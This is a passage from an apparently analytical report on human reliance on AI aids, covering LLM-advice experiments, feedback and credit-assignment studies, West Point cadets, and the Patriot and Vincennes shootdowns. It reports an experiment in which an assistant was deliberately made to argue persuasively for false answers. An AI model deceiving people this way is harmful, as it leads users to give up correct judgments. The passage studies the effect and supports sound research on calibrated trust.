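People without the answers still noticed some of the errors. In the first four conversations of Experiment 3, the assistant persuaded 81 percent of those who disagreed with it when it defended the truth and 48 percent when it defended a falsehood. But people who had heard four false arguments were no more sceptical of the fifth argument than anyone else. They seem to have rejected particular claims without trusting the assistant less. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may need outside confirmation before they conclude that an adviser is unreliable. If the same is true of a crew, its members could correctly override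 an aid several times in the morning and still rely on it just as much in the afternoon.

Half of the students in Experiment 3 saw a one-line message stating which answer was correct instead of having a conversation. This is closer to the bare label that an identification aid puts on a screen. The messages were much less persuasive than the conversations. When answers were shown, 25 percent of students followed a message from a source with a perfect record, and 6 percent followed one from a source that had always been wrong. Without answers, the figures were 19 and 16 percent. Feedback therefore had a similar effect on reliance with or without an argument, but reliance on a persuasive assistant started from a much higher level.

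### What a perfect record teaches

Among students whose assistant had been right four times, 67 percent of those who saw the answers gave up a correct answer when the assistant made its first mistake in the fifth conversation, compared with 38 percent of those who didn't. Feedback did, however, protect students from a bad assistant.

These students had good reason to defer to the assistant, because they had just learned that two of their own most confident answers were wrong, while the assistant had been right every time. But in four conversations they could learn only how good it was in general, not where it was likely to fail. A crew that completes an exercise without seeing its aid fail is in the same position.

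Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in language models starts high and that feedback mainly lowers it. Their fourth experiment, which used GPT-5 and adults recruited online, supports this, since 83 percent of those who disagreed with the assistant in the first conversation accepted its answer. Experiment 3 fits less well, because feedback also seems to have raised reliance on a good assistant. The most likely explanation is that people who are unsure of themselves trust the assistant from the start, leaving little room for trust to grow, while people who are sure of their answer need to see the assistant do well before they trust it.

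### Agreement as a substitute for accuracy

People who never learn the right answer can still judge an aid by whether it agrees with them. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, asked online workers to predict whether people at speed-dating events had wanted to see their dates again. Each worker made 30 predictions with help from a machine-learning model and never learned what the daters had decided. For the first 20, the researchers picked cases on which people in a pilot study had been confident and at least 80 percent had given the same answer, though it was not always the right one. They built models that matched the majority's answer in 40, 70 or 100 percent of those cases. The more often the model had matched the majority, the more the workers followed it in the last ten cases.

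In a second experiment, Lu and Yin told the workers after the first 20 cases what share of those cases the model had got right. From then on, the workers' reliance on the model depended mostly on that figure, and how often the model had agreed with them no longer mattered.

How well agreement works as a substitute depends on the user's own skill. Suppose there are two possible answers, the user is right with probability p, the aid is right with probability q, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). A user who is right 80 percent of the time will agree with a 90-percent-accurate aid in 74 percent of cases and with a 60-percent-accurate aid in 56 percent, so agreement helps to tell a good aid from a poor one. But a user who is right half the time will agree with any aid half the time, whatever its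 accuracy. The students in the experiments by Jones and colleagues were in that position, and their confidence was little help, since 45 percent of the answers they gave with at least 90 percent confidence were wrong.

The aid's errors may also not be independent of the user's, for instance if the aid learned from the decisions of people with the same training. A user who is right 80 percent of the time will agree with a flawless aid 80 percent of the time, but will always agree with an aid that makes exactly the same mistakes they do. A user who judged the aids by agreement would therefore prefer the second one, which can never correct them.

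Agreement did not increase reliance in every experiment. In *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms*, Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues (2022) asked 493 people to predict whether criminal defendants would be arrested again. They randomly varied how often a model agreed with participants and whether participants learned the outcomes. Past agreement had almost no effect on how far people followed the model later. It made them more confident in their own predictions, but only if they had not learned the outcomes. The result may differ from those of other experiments because Fogliato and colleagues varied agreement on hard cases, in which people were unsure and had little reason to hold a disagreement against the model. They also told everyone that the model's probabilities were well calibrated, so participants may have had less need to judge it by how often it agreed with them.

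Some military decisions have no correct answer to report. In medical triage, for example, experts often disagree about whom to treat first. Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025) examined triage in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, a pilot study funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. They asked 263 civilians without medical training to choose between casualties, then showed them what a simulated decision-maker had done in similar cases. When its choices matched theirs, the odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as great. The researchers measured stated trust, not whether participants would follow the advice, and they recommend repeating the work in military exercises. If nobody can say which choice was right, an exercise cannot correct a user who trusts an aid only because it agrees with them.

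People can also trust an aid too much when two of its parts agree. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, had 240 people judge the prices of used cars with an AI system that combined an assessment based on photographs with one based on specifications. The researchers chose the cars so that the system's overall advice was right 75 percent of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed. Participants who could see the assessments agree followed the advice more often, whether it was right or wrong. Seeing them conflict made no difference to their decisions. In a headquarters, a target flagged by both an image-recognition program and a radio-intercept program will look doubly confirmed. Whether it is depends on how often the two programs are wrong together, which a staff can learn only from a record of results.

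### Ten studies out of 74

In most research on AI advice, participants don't get the feedback they would learn from. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined 74 studies that Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone had pooled in 2024. The 2024 analysis found that people working with an AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. Berger and colleagues found that only 10 of the studies gave participants outcome feedback in any condition. In a typical study, people came for a single session, had no practice and worked through about 30 cases without learning how they had done.

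Both analyses subtract the performance of the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, from their performance together, and express the difference in standard deviations. A positive result means the combination beat both. The user in the earlier example, who got 76 aircraft right with an aid that would have got 80 right by itself, would have a negative result. The 74 studies supplied 370 such results.

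| Conditions in the study | Number of results | Estimated difference | 95 percent interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No outcome feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Outcome feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| AI explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| AI explanations with feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

The first two rows give weak evidence in favour of feedback. The model's estimate of the difference between them is 0.34, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.69. Berger and colleagues also report a Bayes factor of only 2.4 for feedback, which means the data are 2.4 times as probable if feedback has an effect as if it has none.

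The evidence is stronger for studies where the AI explained its advice. In those studies, the estimated difference between having and not having feedback is 0.60 (interval 0 to 0.94), with a Bayes factor of 21. In studies without explanations, the Bayes factor is 0.59, which leans slightly against an effect of feedback. One possible reason is that an explanation gives people something to learn from, such as which features of a case the AI relied on, but they can find out whether those features are a good guide only if they see the results. Without results, an explanation may just make the advice more convincing. If so, adding explanations to a military aid could make its users worse at catching errors unless their training includes the answers.

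Berger and colleagues stress that these comparisons are correlational. None of the 74 studies varied feedback at random, so studies that provided it may have differed in other ways, such as having easier tasks. The direction of the results stayed the same when the researchers controlled, one at a time, for the other factors considered in the 2024 analysis. However, the 98 results with feedback come from only ten studies, and the 24 with both feedback and explanations come from at most ten, so there is much less independent evidence than 98 or 24 separate studies would provide.

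The analysis may also understate what feedback can do, because most studies report an average over the whole session, which mixes people's first attempts with later ones made after they had learned something. In the three studies where Berger and colleagues could follow participants case by case, people came to side with the AI more when it was better than they were, but only if they had informative signals to learn from.

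The reanalysis and Experiment 3 by Jones and colleagues, which did assign feedback at random, together make it likely that showing people the answers helps them rely on AI advice more appropriately. The size of the improvement is very uncertain.

### One score for fourteen decisions

In most of the work so far, people got an answer immediately or not at all. Commanders often get a result late, and it reflects many decisions together. Parakh and Feigh (2026) studied this kind of feedback with a naval battle game in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, which the US Office of Naval Research funded. They analyzed data from 26 adults under 40, all of whom played video games.

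Each side in the game has an aircraft carrier and five aircraft. Once a minute, for up to seven minutes, the player decides how many aircraft to send to defend their own carrier and how many to attack the enemy's. One AI adviser, DefenseAI, recommends how many to send to defend, and another, OffenseAI, recommends how many to send to attack. Each uses only data about its own part of the battle. The player has 30 seconds to enter each decision while the fighting continues. An aircraft lasts at most two minutes after launch and cannot fly again, so a player who launches all five early has none left for later.

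The score was the damage to the enemy carrier minus the damage to the player's own. The screen showed a running score for each side throughout the game and a final score at the end, with negative values shown as zero. Players never learned whether a particular recommendation had been right.

Both advisers gave imperfect advice. DefenseAI tended to recommend launching several defenders together as soon as enemy aircraft appeared, but players scored best when they waited and sent defenders out gradually. OffenseAI tended to recommend attacking early, but the timing of the attack affected the score less, so players mainly had to override DefenseAI to do better.

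Everyone played two practice games and then six that counted, and Parakh and Feigh compared each player's strategy from one game to the next. Players changed their strategy more after bad games than after good ones. Changes were most common among those who had put nearly everything into attack and those who had defended in the way DefenseAI favoured. Players who held most of their aircraft for defence tended to keep doing so, whatever the score. Players moved towards caution more after heavy defeats than after clear wins (p = 0.043), but the difference was not statistically significant for milder results.

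After a bad game, many players delayed their attack but kept the same defensive approach, although the defensive decision mattered more and was losing them points. Parakh and Feigh suggest that these players blamed the defeat on insufficient defence and held aircraft back from the attack as a reserve. Their guess was reasonable, but the problem was when they launched their defenders.

Researchers in machine learning call this difficulty the credit assignment problem. When a reward arrives only after a series of actions, it is hard to work out which of them produced it. In a full game the player responds to seven recommendations from each adviser, fourteen in all, and gets one final score. The players had six games. They would have needed at least fourteen to work out from the final scores how many points each response added or subtracted, even if those amounts were the same in every game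 and luck played no part.

The real problem is harder because early decisions affect later ones. A player who launches three aircraft in the second minute has fewer available in the sixth. If the carrier then takes heavy damage, the running score shows when it happened, but the cause may be a decision made four minutes earlier. The player is likely to blame whichever recommendation is on the screen at the time.

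Having two advisers adds to the difficulty. A player who follows both in one game and overrides both in the next may learn which approach scored better, but not which adviser's advice affected the score. To separate their effects, the player would have to follow one and override the other for a few games, and players trying to win have little reason to do that.

The scores were also a poor guide to the quality of the advisers. Parakh and Feigh used fully trained versions of both advisers in the medium and hard games and poorly trained versions in the easy ones. Since scores were higher in the easy games, a player who judged the advisers by score would have tended to prefer the worse versions. This is a wicked learning environment in Hogarth's sense, because players would have drawn the wrong lesson about the advice from accurate scores. An exercise could mislead participants in the same way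 if its staff introduced an aid during the easy opening days and a better version for the final battle.

The evidence on misplaced blame is weaker than the evidence on missing answers. Parakh and Feigh inferred blame from what players did next, and have not yet analysed the questionnaires in which players commented on each adviser. They also identified the best strategy from the scores in these same games rather than proving it was best. The published coefficients imply that the main test on attack timing used only about 27 pairs of consecutive games. That test compares raw counts without adjusting for how many players had attacked early or late to begin with. Only about two of the pairs began with a late attack and a bad score, too few to tell whether late attackers are less inclined to change than early ones.

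An instrumented range would solve only part of this problem. Its sensors can show whether an aircraft was hostile, and so whether an identification aid was right. To judge a recommendation to launch three defenders, reviewers also need to know what would have happened with two or four, which sensors can't record. Reviewers would have to replay the battle in a simulation, changing one decision at a time, and rely on the simulation to predict the consequences correctly.

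### From students to trained staffs

None of these experiments used military staffs, and most of their percentages will not apply to them. The students who talked to the language model had no reward for right answers or penalty for wrong ones. The assistant's arguments for false answers were also deliberately misleading, whereas a military aid normally errs by accident. These studies cannot show whether higher stakes would make an officer check more carefully or become more reluctant to overrule the machine.

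Trained people also have knowledge that the students lacked, and knowledge can partly replace feedback. In a 2000 experiment by Yaniv and Kleinberger, discussed by Jones and colleagues, people estimated the dates of historical events and learned to tell good human advisers from bad ones without seeing any answers. They could recognise a bad adviser from an obvious error, such as dating the US Constitution to 1450. An experienced air defence officer would likewise notice if an aid labelled an airliner as a missile. But a good aid makes few such obvious mistakes, and the officer may be as unsure about subtler ones as the students were. Students who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about a subject were no harder to persuade, but this is weak evidence about real experts because only 3 percent of the ratings were "advanced". In another experiment, West Point cadets, who are closer to the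 people who will use these aids, identified aircraft with an AI adviser.

All of these experiments took place in a single session, so they show little about how long such learning lasts. A crew may use its aid months after the exercise. Within 45 days, Navy pilots lost the bombing accuracy they had gained at their school. A sense of when to doubt an aid might fade as quickly, or it might last if the crew keeps using the aid and seeing results. Five conversations or six games were also too few for anyone to learn a detailed pattern of errors. A study of that kind of learning would need hundreds of cases with an aid that is usually right.

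The results carry over best when they depend more on missing information than on who took part. A staff officer who never learns whether the aid was right, and cannot check independently, has no more evidence of its accuracy than a student has. Experience would help a commander guess better why a battle went badly, but with fourteen decisions and one score, many explanations would still fit the result.

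## West Point cadets identifying aircraft with an AI adviser

In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, a US Army officer academy, identified aircraft with help from an adviser that was sometimes an AI. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares them with 702 civilians aged 25 or younger who had attended university and had done the same task in 2022. The cadets followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as the civilians, which Kahn and colleagues take as a sign that military education helps people judge when to rely on AI. But the cadets were also much better at recognising the aircraft, which may explain a good part of the difference.

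### The task

Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or an adversary's by checking its wing taper, wing tips and tail against a guide. They started with five practice pictures, with no time limit, and learned at once whether each answer was right. Ten test pictures followed, with 10 or 7 seconds to answer. The last five were harder because the researchers had completely hidden one of the three features.

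After participants gave a first answer, an adviser usually gave its own identification, and participants could keep or change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either having "undergone extensive testing and training" or still being in testing. For each picture, they randomized both the description and whether the advice was right.

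The adviser was therefore right about half the time, however it was described, which is no better than a coin toss on a question with two possible answers. Participants got feedback only in the practice rounds, which had no adviser, so they could learn how good they were at the task but not how good the adviser was. As a result, the experiment measured their existing habits in using advice.

### What the percentages count

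Kahn and colleagues looked for automation bias and algorithm aversion in answers about the five easier pictures, where a careful participant could check the AI's answer against the guide.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rounds counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed to the AI's wrong answer ("automation bias") | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not change to the AI's right answer ("algorithm aversion") | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

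The paper describes these as rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but the totals do not fit that description. The 236 cadets saw 1,180 easier pictures and got AI advice on about 44 percent of all pictures, which would be about 519 of the easier ones. The 516 rounds seem to be all the easier ones with AI advice, including those in which the AI agreed with the cadet. The civilians' total also fits this reading.

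About half of the advice was wrong, so the cadets followed roughly 20 of 258 wrong recommendations (8 percent) and the civilians 143 of 796 (18 percent). These rates measure automation bias better than the published 3.9 and 9.0 percent, whose denominators also include rounds with correct advice.

A more serious problem is that the figures for algorithm aversion probably count many cadets who agreed with the AI as having rejected its advice. The AI gave the cadets correct advice about 258 times, and in 229 of those rounds they did not change their answer. If these were all rejections, the cadets would have misidentified at least 89 percent of the aircraft at first, on a task where guessing gets half of them right. In most of these rounds, the cadet had probably already answered correctly, so there was nothing to change. The 44.4 percent figure therefore does not show how often cadets rejected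 correct advice, or that they were as averse to AI as the civilians. It also does not support the paper's conclusion that both groups underused the AI more than they overused it.

The researchers recorded everyone's first answers, so their data could be used to calculate how often people gave up a right answer for a wrong one, and how often they kept a wrong answer when the AI was right. During practice, cadets got 77 percent right and civilians 52 percent. If they were equally accurate in the test, cadets would have given up roughly 10 percent of their right answers when the AI contradicted them, and civilians about 35 percent. The time limit probably lowered accuracy, so these estimates are only illustrative, but the real gap between the groups is probably wider than the published one.

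The paper also includes a regression on 870 rounds with wrong AI advice, adjusted for age, sex, practice score, attitudes to AI and AI background. The estimated probability of following the advice was 8.3 percent for cadets (95 percent interval 4.4 to 12.1) and 18.2 percent for civilians (15.0 to 21.3). The coefficient for West Point was −0.937 (standard error 0.371), so the cadets' odds of following wrong advice were about 0.39 times the civilians' (interval 0.19 to 0.81). This is good evidence of a difference, but its size is uncertain because the cadets made only 20 such errors.

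### The case for military education

All West Point cadets learn something about AI, and the academy made "The Human and the Machine" its theme for the 2024–25 academic year. The cadets scored nearly twice as high as the civilians on AI knowledge. They were more enthusiastic about AI's uses but also more likely to call it dangerous. On balance, the cadets disagreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while the civilians agreed.

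The cadets also paid attention to how well tested the adviser was. They changed their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6 percent when it was described as still in testing. For civilians, the figures were 11.7 and 11.4 percent. Neither group distinguished much between human and AI advisers. The paper's summary tables give overall switching rates about twice as high as these, so comparisons between the rates are more trustworthy than the rates themselves.

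Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of "justified confidence", and an officer should rely more on a well-tested system. But in this experiment the description was unrelated to the adviser's accuracy, so the cadets were responding to an unsupported claim. Officers also need to ask whether a system was tested in conditions like their own, which the Sparrow missile was not.

If AI education explained the cadets' results, people with more AI background should have followed wrong advice less often. The regression showed no such effect, and the cadets' advantage remained after adjusting for background. However, the index of AI background is crude because it combines two quiz questions with self-reported experience and familiarity with AI. A straight-line regression could also miss a curved relationship.

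The civilians' data came from an earlier study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), which gave the same task to 9,000 adults in nine countries and did find a curve. People with the least AI background changed their answers after AI advice 20 percent of the time. The rate rose to a peak of 25 percent among people with more background, then fell to 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that a little knowledge makes people overconfident about AI, while more knowledge teaches them its limits. But these rates combine responses to right and wrong advice, so they don't show who follows AI when they shouldn't.

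Horowitz and Kahn's fitted equation puts the cadets almost exactly at the peak of this curve, where people follow AI most, whereas Kahn and colleagues place them further along, towards good calibration. In the equation, the log-odds of switching depend on the background index b through 1.289b − 1.547b², which is highest at b = 1.289/(2 × 1.547), or about 0.42. The cadets averaged 0.41. The raw averages, unadjusted for other factors, peak at about 0.2, which would put the cadets past the top. The later paper also weights the parts of the index differently, so the curve is a poor guide to what cadets should do.

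### Skill, selection and timing

A simpler explanation is that more of the cadets than of the civilians could identify the aircraft themselves. The civilians had learned from the practice feedback that they were doing little better than guessing. If the advice from an extensively tested adviser then differed from their answer, it was reasonable for them to change it, even though the advice was sometimes wrong.

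*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* supports this explanation. In its two experiments, participants had to distinguish enemies from civilian allies and then heard random advice from a robot. The advice reduced their accuracy by about 20 percent, but when their first answer was right, they were more confident and less likely to change it.

The West Point regression adjusts for practice scores, but these cover only five pictures and so measure ability poorly. If all the civilians had been equally able, luck alone would have given their scores a standard deviation of about 0.22, close to the actual 0.25. Adjusting for such a noisy score removes only part of the difference in skill, and the rest can show up as an effect of West Point.

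If skill is the main explanation, ordinary identification training would also help crews catch an aid's mistakes. It would help much less in cases that mislead both the crew and the aid.

The comparison also cannot separate the effects of a West Point education from those of admissions. The course director invited 529 cadets, and the 236 who volunteered earned a small bonus in a compulsory course. The cadets were at an American academy, while the civilians came from nine countries, and the regression does not adjust for country. Testing cadets on arrival and again before graduation, alongside students at a civilian university, would give a much better estimate of what the education contributes.

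The three years between the surveys also complicate the comparison. Kahn and colleagues argue that the aircraft task has not changed and that the average person still knows little about AI. But most of the civilians had probably never used a chatbot in 2022. By 2025 they might have become warier after seeing chatbots make things up, or more trusting after finding them useful. A new civilian sample would show whether the gap still exists.

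Defense One's report on the study, *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026), overstates the evidence, because the experiment did not train anyone. Horowitz was more careful, telling Defense One that such training "could be effective" and that the cadets' education is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

### Why one error might shrink and not the other

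In the published results, cadets over-relied on the AI less than civilians did but under-relied on it just as much. If better measurements confirmed this pattern, one-sided feedback could explain it, because people who see results only for the advice they accept can correct only their over-reliance.

Teaching could do the same if it concentrates on automation bias. The 2023 political declaration on military AI, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, calls for training that reduces automation bias. That provision does not mention the opposite error of rejecting correct output. Kahn and colleagues warn that this error can be just as harmful, as when the USS Vincennes shot down an airliner in 1988.

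If the cadets simply distrusted advice, the results would look different, because they would reject more right corrections than civilians as well as more wrong ones. Such distrust would have helped in this experiment, since a cadet who can identify 77 percent of aircraft alone does best to ignore an adviser that is right half the time. If the aid were right 95 percent of the time, a cadet who ignored it would still identify only 77 percent of aircraft, instead of the 95 percent possible by following it. A fairer test of calibrated reliance would use an aid that is usually right and makes its errors in circumstances that people can recognise.

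### Officers' trust and soldiers' decisions

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports on an October 2023 survey that asked more senior officers, at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, about hypothetical AI systems with varying features. The officers trusted AI more when its purpose was non-lethal, when it was precise and under some human control, and when there was international oversight. Lushenko argues that this contradicts the claim that service members defer to machines uncritically, and cites similar research on senior British officers.

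However, stated trust is weak evidence of what officers would do. In the West Point study, cadets and civilians had almost the same average trust score (0.61 and 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1), yet cadets were much less likely to follow wrong advice. Raising trust also does not necessarily improve reliance. Tucker (2026), in *Will airmen trust AI?*, writes that getting Air Force leaders and operators comfortable with AI agents will require new doctrine, training and permissions. Airmen who are more comfortable may override correct advice less often but also accept wrong advice more often.

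A larger study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), examined decisions about strikes in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel and a close replica of a real targeting aid (abstract reproduced in Schneier, 2026, *AI for Military Support*). One of the researchers, Shereshevsky (2026), explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI, especially if many civilians might be harmed. The gap disappeared when participants got more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

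They call the gap algorithm aversion, but approval rates alone cannot show whether people were rejecting good advice. If a real aid picks worse targets than intelligence officers do, approving fewer of its targets is good judgment. Extra detail could also increase approval of wrong targets as well as right ones. Shereshevsky stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

The cadets, by contrast, treated human and AI advisers almost alike. The stakes may explain the difference, since the cadets were labelling pictures of aircraft, while the Israeli participants were deciding whether to approve strikes that could kill civilians. Those civilians were imaginary, but they seem to have affected how people used the aid. If so, a crew that trains on a range without simulated civilians may rely on its aid differently when real civilians are present.

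## Air defence crews in 1988 and 2003: what drills taught about the system

In the Iraq war of 2003, US Army Patriot missile crews shot down two friendly aircraft after trusting software that had reported incoming missiles that did not exist. In 1988, the crew of the US Navy cruiser USS Vincennes had acted against correct tracking data from the ship's Aegis combat system when they shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Training clearly contributed to the Patriot shootdowns. Its part in the Vincennes disaster is less certain, because the ship's displays and the rules for opening fire also made shooting down the airliner more likely.

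### The Tornado

The Patriot is a ground-based system that fires at aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode it fires only when an operator authorises the shot, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. An operator who does nothing in automatic mode therefore accepts the software's classification. The batteries in Iraq were there to stop ballistic missiles, but they could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.

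Early on 23 March 2003, a Patriot crew shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both men aboard. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the crew were watching for ballistic missiles when they saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. Their equipment sent an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) query, which a friendly aircraft answers automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

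The crew had few ways to check the label. The Tornado's IFF had failed, probably because it had lost power, and nothing in the cockpit showed the fault. The battery could send encrypted queries but had no codes loaded for the simpler mode that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio and could not see the wider air picture.

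The crew's best check would have been to wait, since the inquiry found that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that a separate American investigation concluded the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement.

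### The F-18

Two days later, according to *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and hit it with a missile, but nobody was hurt. About a week after that, a Patriot shot down a Navy F-18 and killed its pilot.

John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on the Patriot since the late 1970s, explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that a safety measure contributed to this last shootdown. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before any launch, so they had batteries keep their launchers on standby, which let the software stay in automatic mode without being able to fire. Then radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to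 ready, intending only to prepare them. But in automatic mode a ready launcher fires, and the first available one did. The interceptor's seeker searched for a ballistic missile, found none and locked on to the F-18, which was nearby.

Nobody made a clear decision to accept or override the system. The director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. The standby procedure was less than two weeks old. It changed the effect of a familiar action after the crews had finished their training, as a software update can. An Army board recommended a reprimand because the director had not aborted the interceptor in flight. Hawley considers the board's criticism hindsight and doubts that the launch crew knew they had engaged an aircraft.

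### What Patriot crews had practised

The Defense Science Board (2005) reviewed the Patriot's performance in Iraq and found that the Army had trained operators to trust the software and let it run largely automatically. Relying on the software this way makes sense under heavy missile attack. In Iraq, however, the Patriots faced nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft made some 41,000 flights, more than 4,000 for every missile.

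The ratio of friendly flights to missiles affects how far a crew should trust a missile label, even if the software never changes. Suppose the software recognises every real missile and mislabels one friendly flight in 10,000 as a missile. The table compares the Iraq war with an invented drill that has the same number of missiles but only 100 friendly flights.

| | Drill | Iraq war |
| --- | --- | --- |
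| Real missiles | 9 | 9 |
| Friendly flights | 100 | 41,000 |
| Friendly flights labelled as missiles (expected) | 0.01 | 4.1 |
| Share of missile labels that are wrong | 0.1% | 31% |

About 99 percent of crews would finish this drill without seeing a false label. They would be right to trust the labels in the drill, but in Iraq nearly a third of the labels would be wrong.

The results in combat were similar. The Patriots engaged all nine missiles and probably stopped every one, but two of their 11 engagements were against friendly aircraft. (*Machine Failing* gives three out of 12, apparently because it includes the F-16 incident, in which no Patriot fired.) Two mistakes in 41,000 flights is a very low error rate, but 18 percent of the engagements were against friendly aircraft.

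The British inquiry found that the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had trained mainly to recognise generic threats, not false alarms or the threats specific to Iraq. In Hogarth's framework, neglecting false alarms is Case C, where the learning setting leaves out part of what people will face. Training on generic threats is closer to Case D, where people prepare for a broader range of cases than they will meet and do not adjust. The software's criteria were also generic, covering anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the inquiry thought they should have been much narrower, given what Iraq was known to have.

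The Army had also drawn the wrong lesson from an earlier war. It first used the Patriot's automatic mode in combat in 1991, against Iraqi Scud missiles, and became very confident in it. But Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, and outside scientists disputed how many Scuds the Patriot had stopped. If the scientists were right, the Army was learning from inflated results, a Case E distortion. It then cut crews' training and assigned less experienced people to the job. In a 1992 paper, Hawley had warned about over-reliance on automatic mode. A specialist on the Army's 2003 investigation later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

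Hawley mainly criticises what the drills rewarded. Units wanted to certify crews for duty quickly, and a crew that carried out a set procedure correctly counted as ready. Crews got prompt, accurate feedback on the procedure, but that feedback did not show whether they could tell a false label from a true one. Hawley writes that rote training left operators "brittle" in the same sense as the software, meaning unable to cope with unusual or ambiguous situations. If so, the operators were a poor safeguard, because they were likely to fail in the same cases as the machine.

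Short drills also leave out the long waits between threats. The general who asked Hawley's laboratory to study the shootdowns described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". An operator who knows a threat will appear within the hour gets no practice at staying alert through days without one.

Some exercises had correctly shown that the encrypted IFF was unreliable, but the Army did not act on the lesson. The Defense Science Board reported that the system had performed poorly in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. If IFF had failed on just 1 percent of flights, 410 friendly flights would have given no reply during the war, compared with nine ballistic missiles. The Army could have taught crews that a missing reply was weak evidence of an enemy.

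### What Aegis showed and what the Vincennes crew believed

Aegis combines a warship's radar, computers, displays and weapons. It did not identify the type of aircraft approaching the Vincennes, so the crew had no recommendation to override. They had to work out what the aircraft was from data such as its height, speed and transponder code.

On 3 July 1988, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, reconstructed the next seven minutes from the ship's recordings. Aegis showed an aircraft that climbed steadily to 13,500 feet inside a civil air corridor and transmitted only the transponder code the airport had assigned it. The crew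 believed the aircraft was an Iranian F-14 fighter diving towards them.

The F-14 label came from a sailor who checked the aircraft's transponder on a separate device and saw a military code associated with Iranian F-14s. Operators had to move the device's search window by hand to follow a target. The window had probably stayed on the airfield, where it may have picked up a military aircraft on the ground. The sailor announced an F-14 over the internal network, and another crew member labelled the track an F-14 on the large display. An officer called out that it might be a commercial aircraft, and the captain, Will Rogers, raised a hand in acknowledgement.

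Rogers was getting correct altitudes until the aircraft was about 15 miles away. Then a petty officer began to report that it was descending, although his own console would have shown it climbing. Rogers's chief adviser on air threats passed this on without checking the console in front of him, and later testified that he "had no reason to doubt them". Within 20 to 30 seconds of the first report of a descent, Rogers decided to fire.

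Sailors on the USS Sides, a frigate about 18 miles away, recalled watching the same aircraft climb. Two recalled taking it for a pilgrim flight and telling their tactical officer, who did not remember hearing this. These recollections date from after the disaster, when everyone knew what the aircraft was, but they suggest that a crew outside the gun battle could read the data correctly.

Kahn and colleagues cite the Vincennes as an example of people rejecting correct output. Judging by the recordings, though, the key people seem to have relied on what colleagues told them without looking at the output.

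### What the Vincennes had practised

The Navy had given the ship top readiness ratings before it sailed, and Fogarty judged its training satisfactory. The crew had practised defending against shore-launched missiles, suicide aircraft and small boats. Because the ship left for the Gulf at short notice, it missed two exercises that ships normally completed before deploying.

One of the Vincennes's exercises had many features of a kind learning environment. On 9 May, off the Philippines, the crew had to pick out 17 American aircraft playing attackers from other aircraft, including ordinary traffic near an air base. The next day, crew and pilots reviewed the attack using the ship's recorded displays. But the crew had told friend from enemy mainly by encrypted IFF (identification friend or foe) signals. In the Gulf they had to tell an Iranian fighter from an Iranian airliner, and neither could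 answer an encrypted American query. The two settings therefore had nothing in common with respect to that cue, which makes this an example of Case F.

The investigation lists no exercise in which an airliner approached during a gun battle. This is another Case C omission, although three exercises on the rules of engagement may have included situations in which the crew should have held fire. The drills also made Rogers's reorganisation of his team look sounder than it was. He had moved his best air-defence officer to a new post beside him, which left a less experienced officer in the old one. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, wrote in his endorsement of the report that the change removed a double check on information under stress, but that Rogers could not have foreseen this from previous drills.

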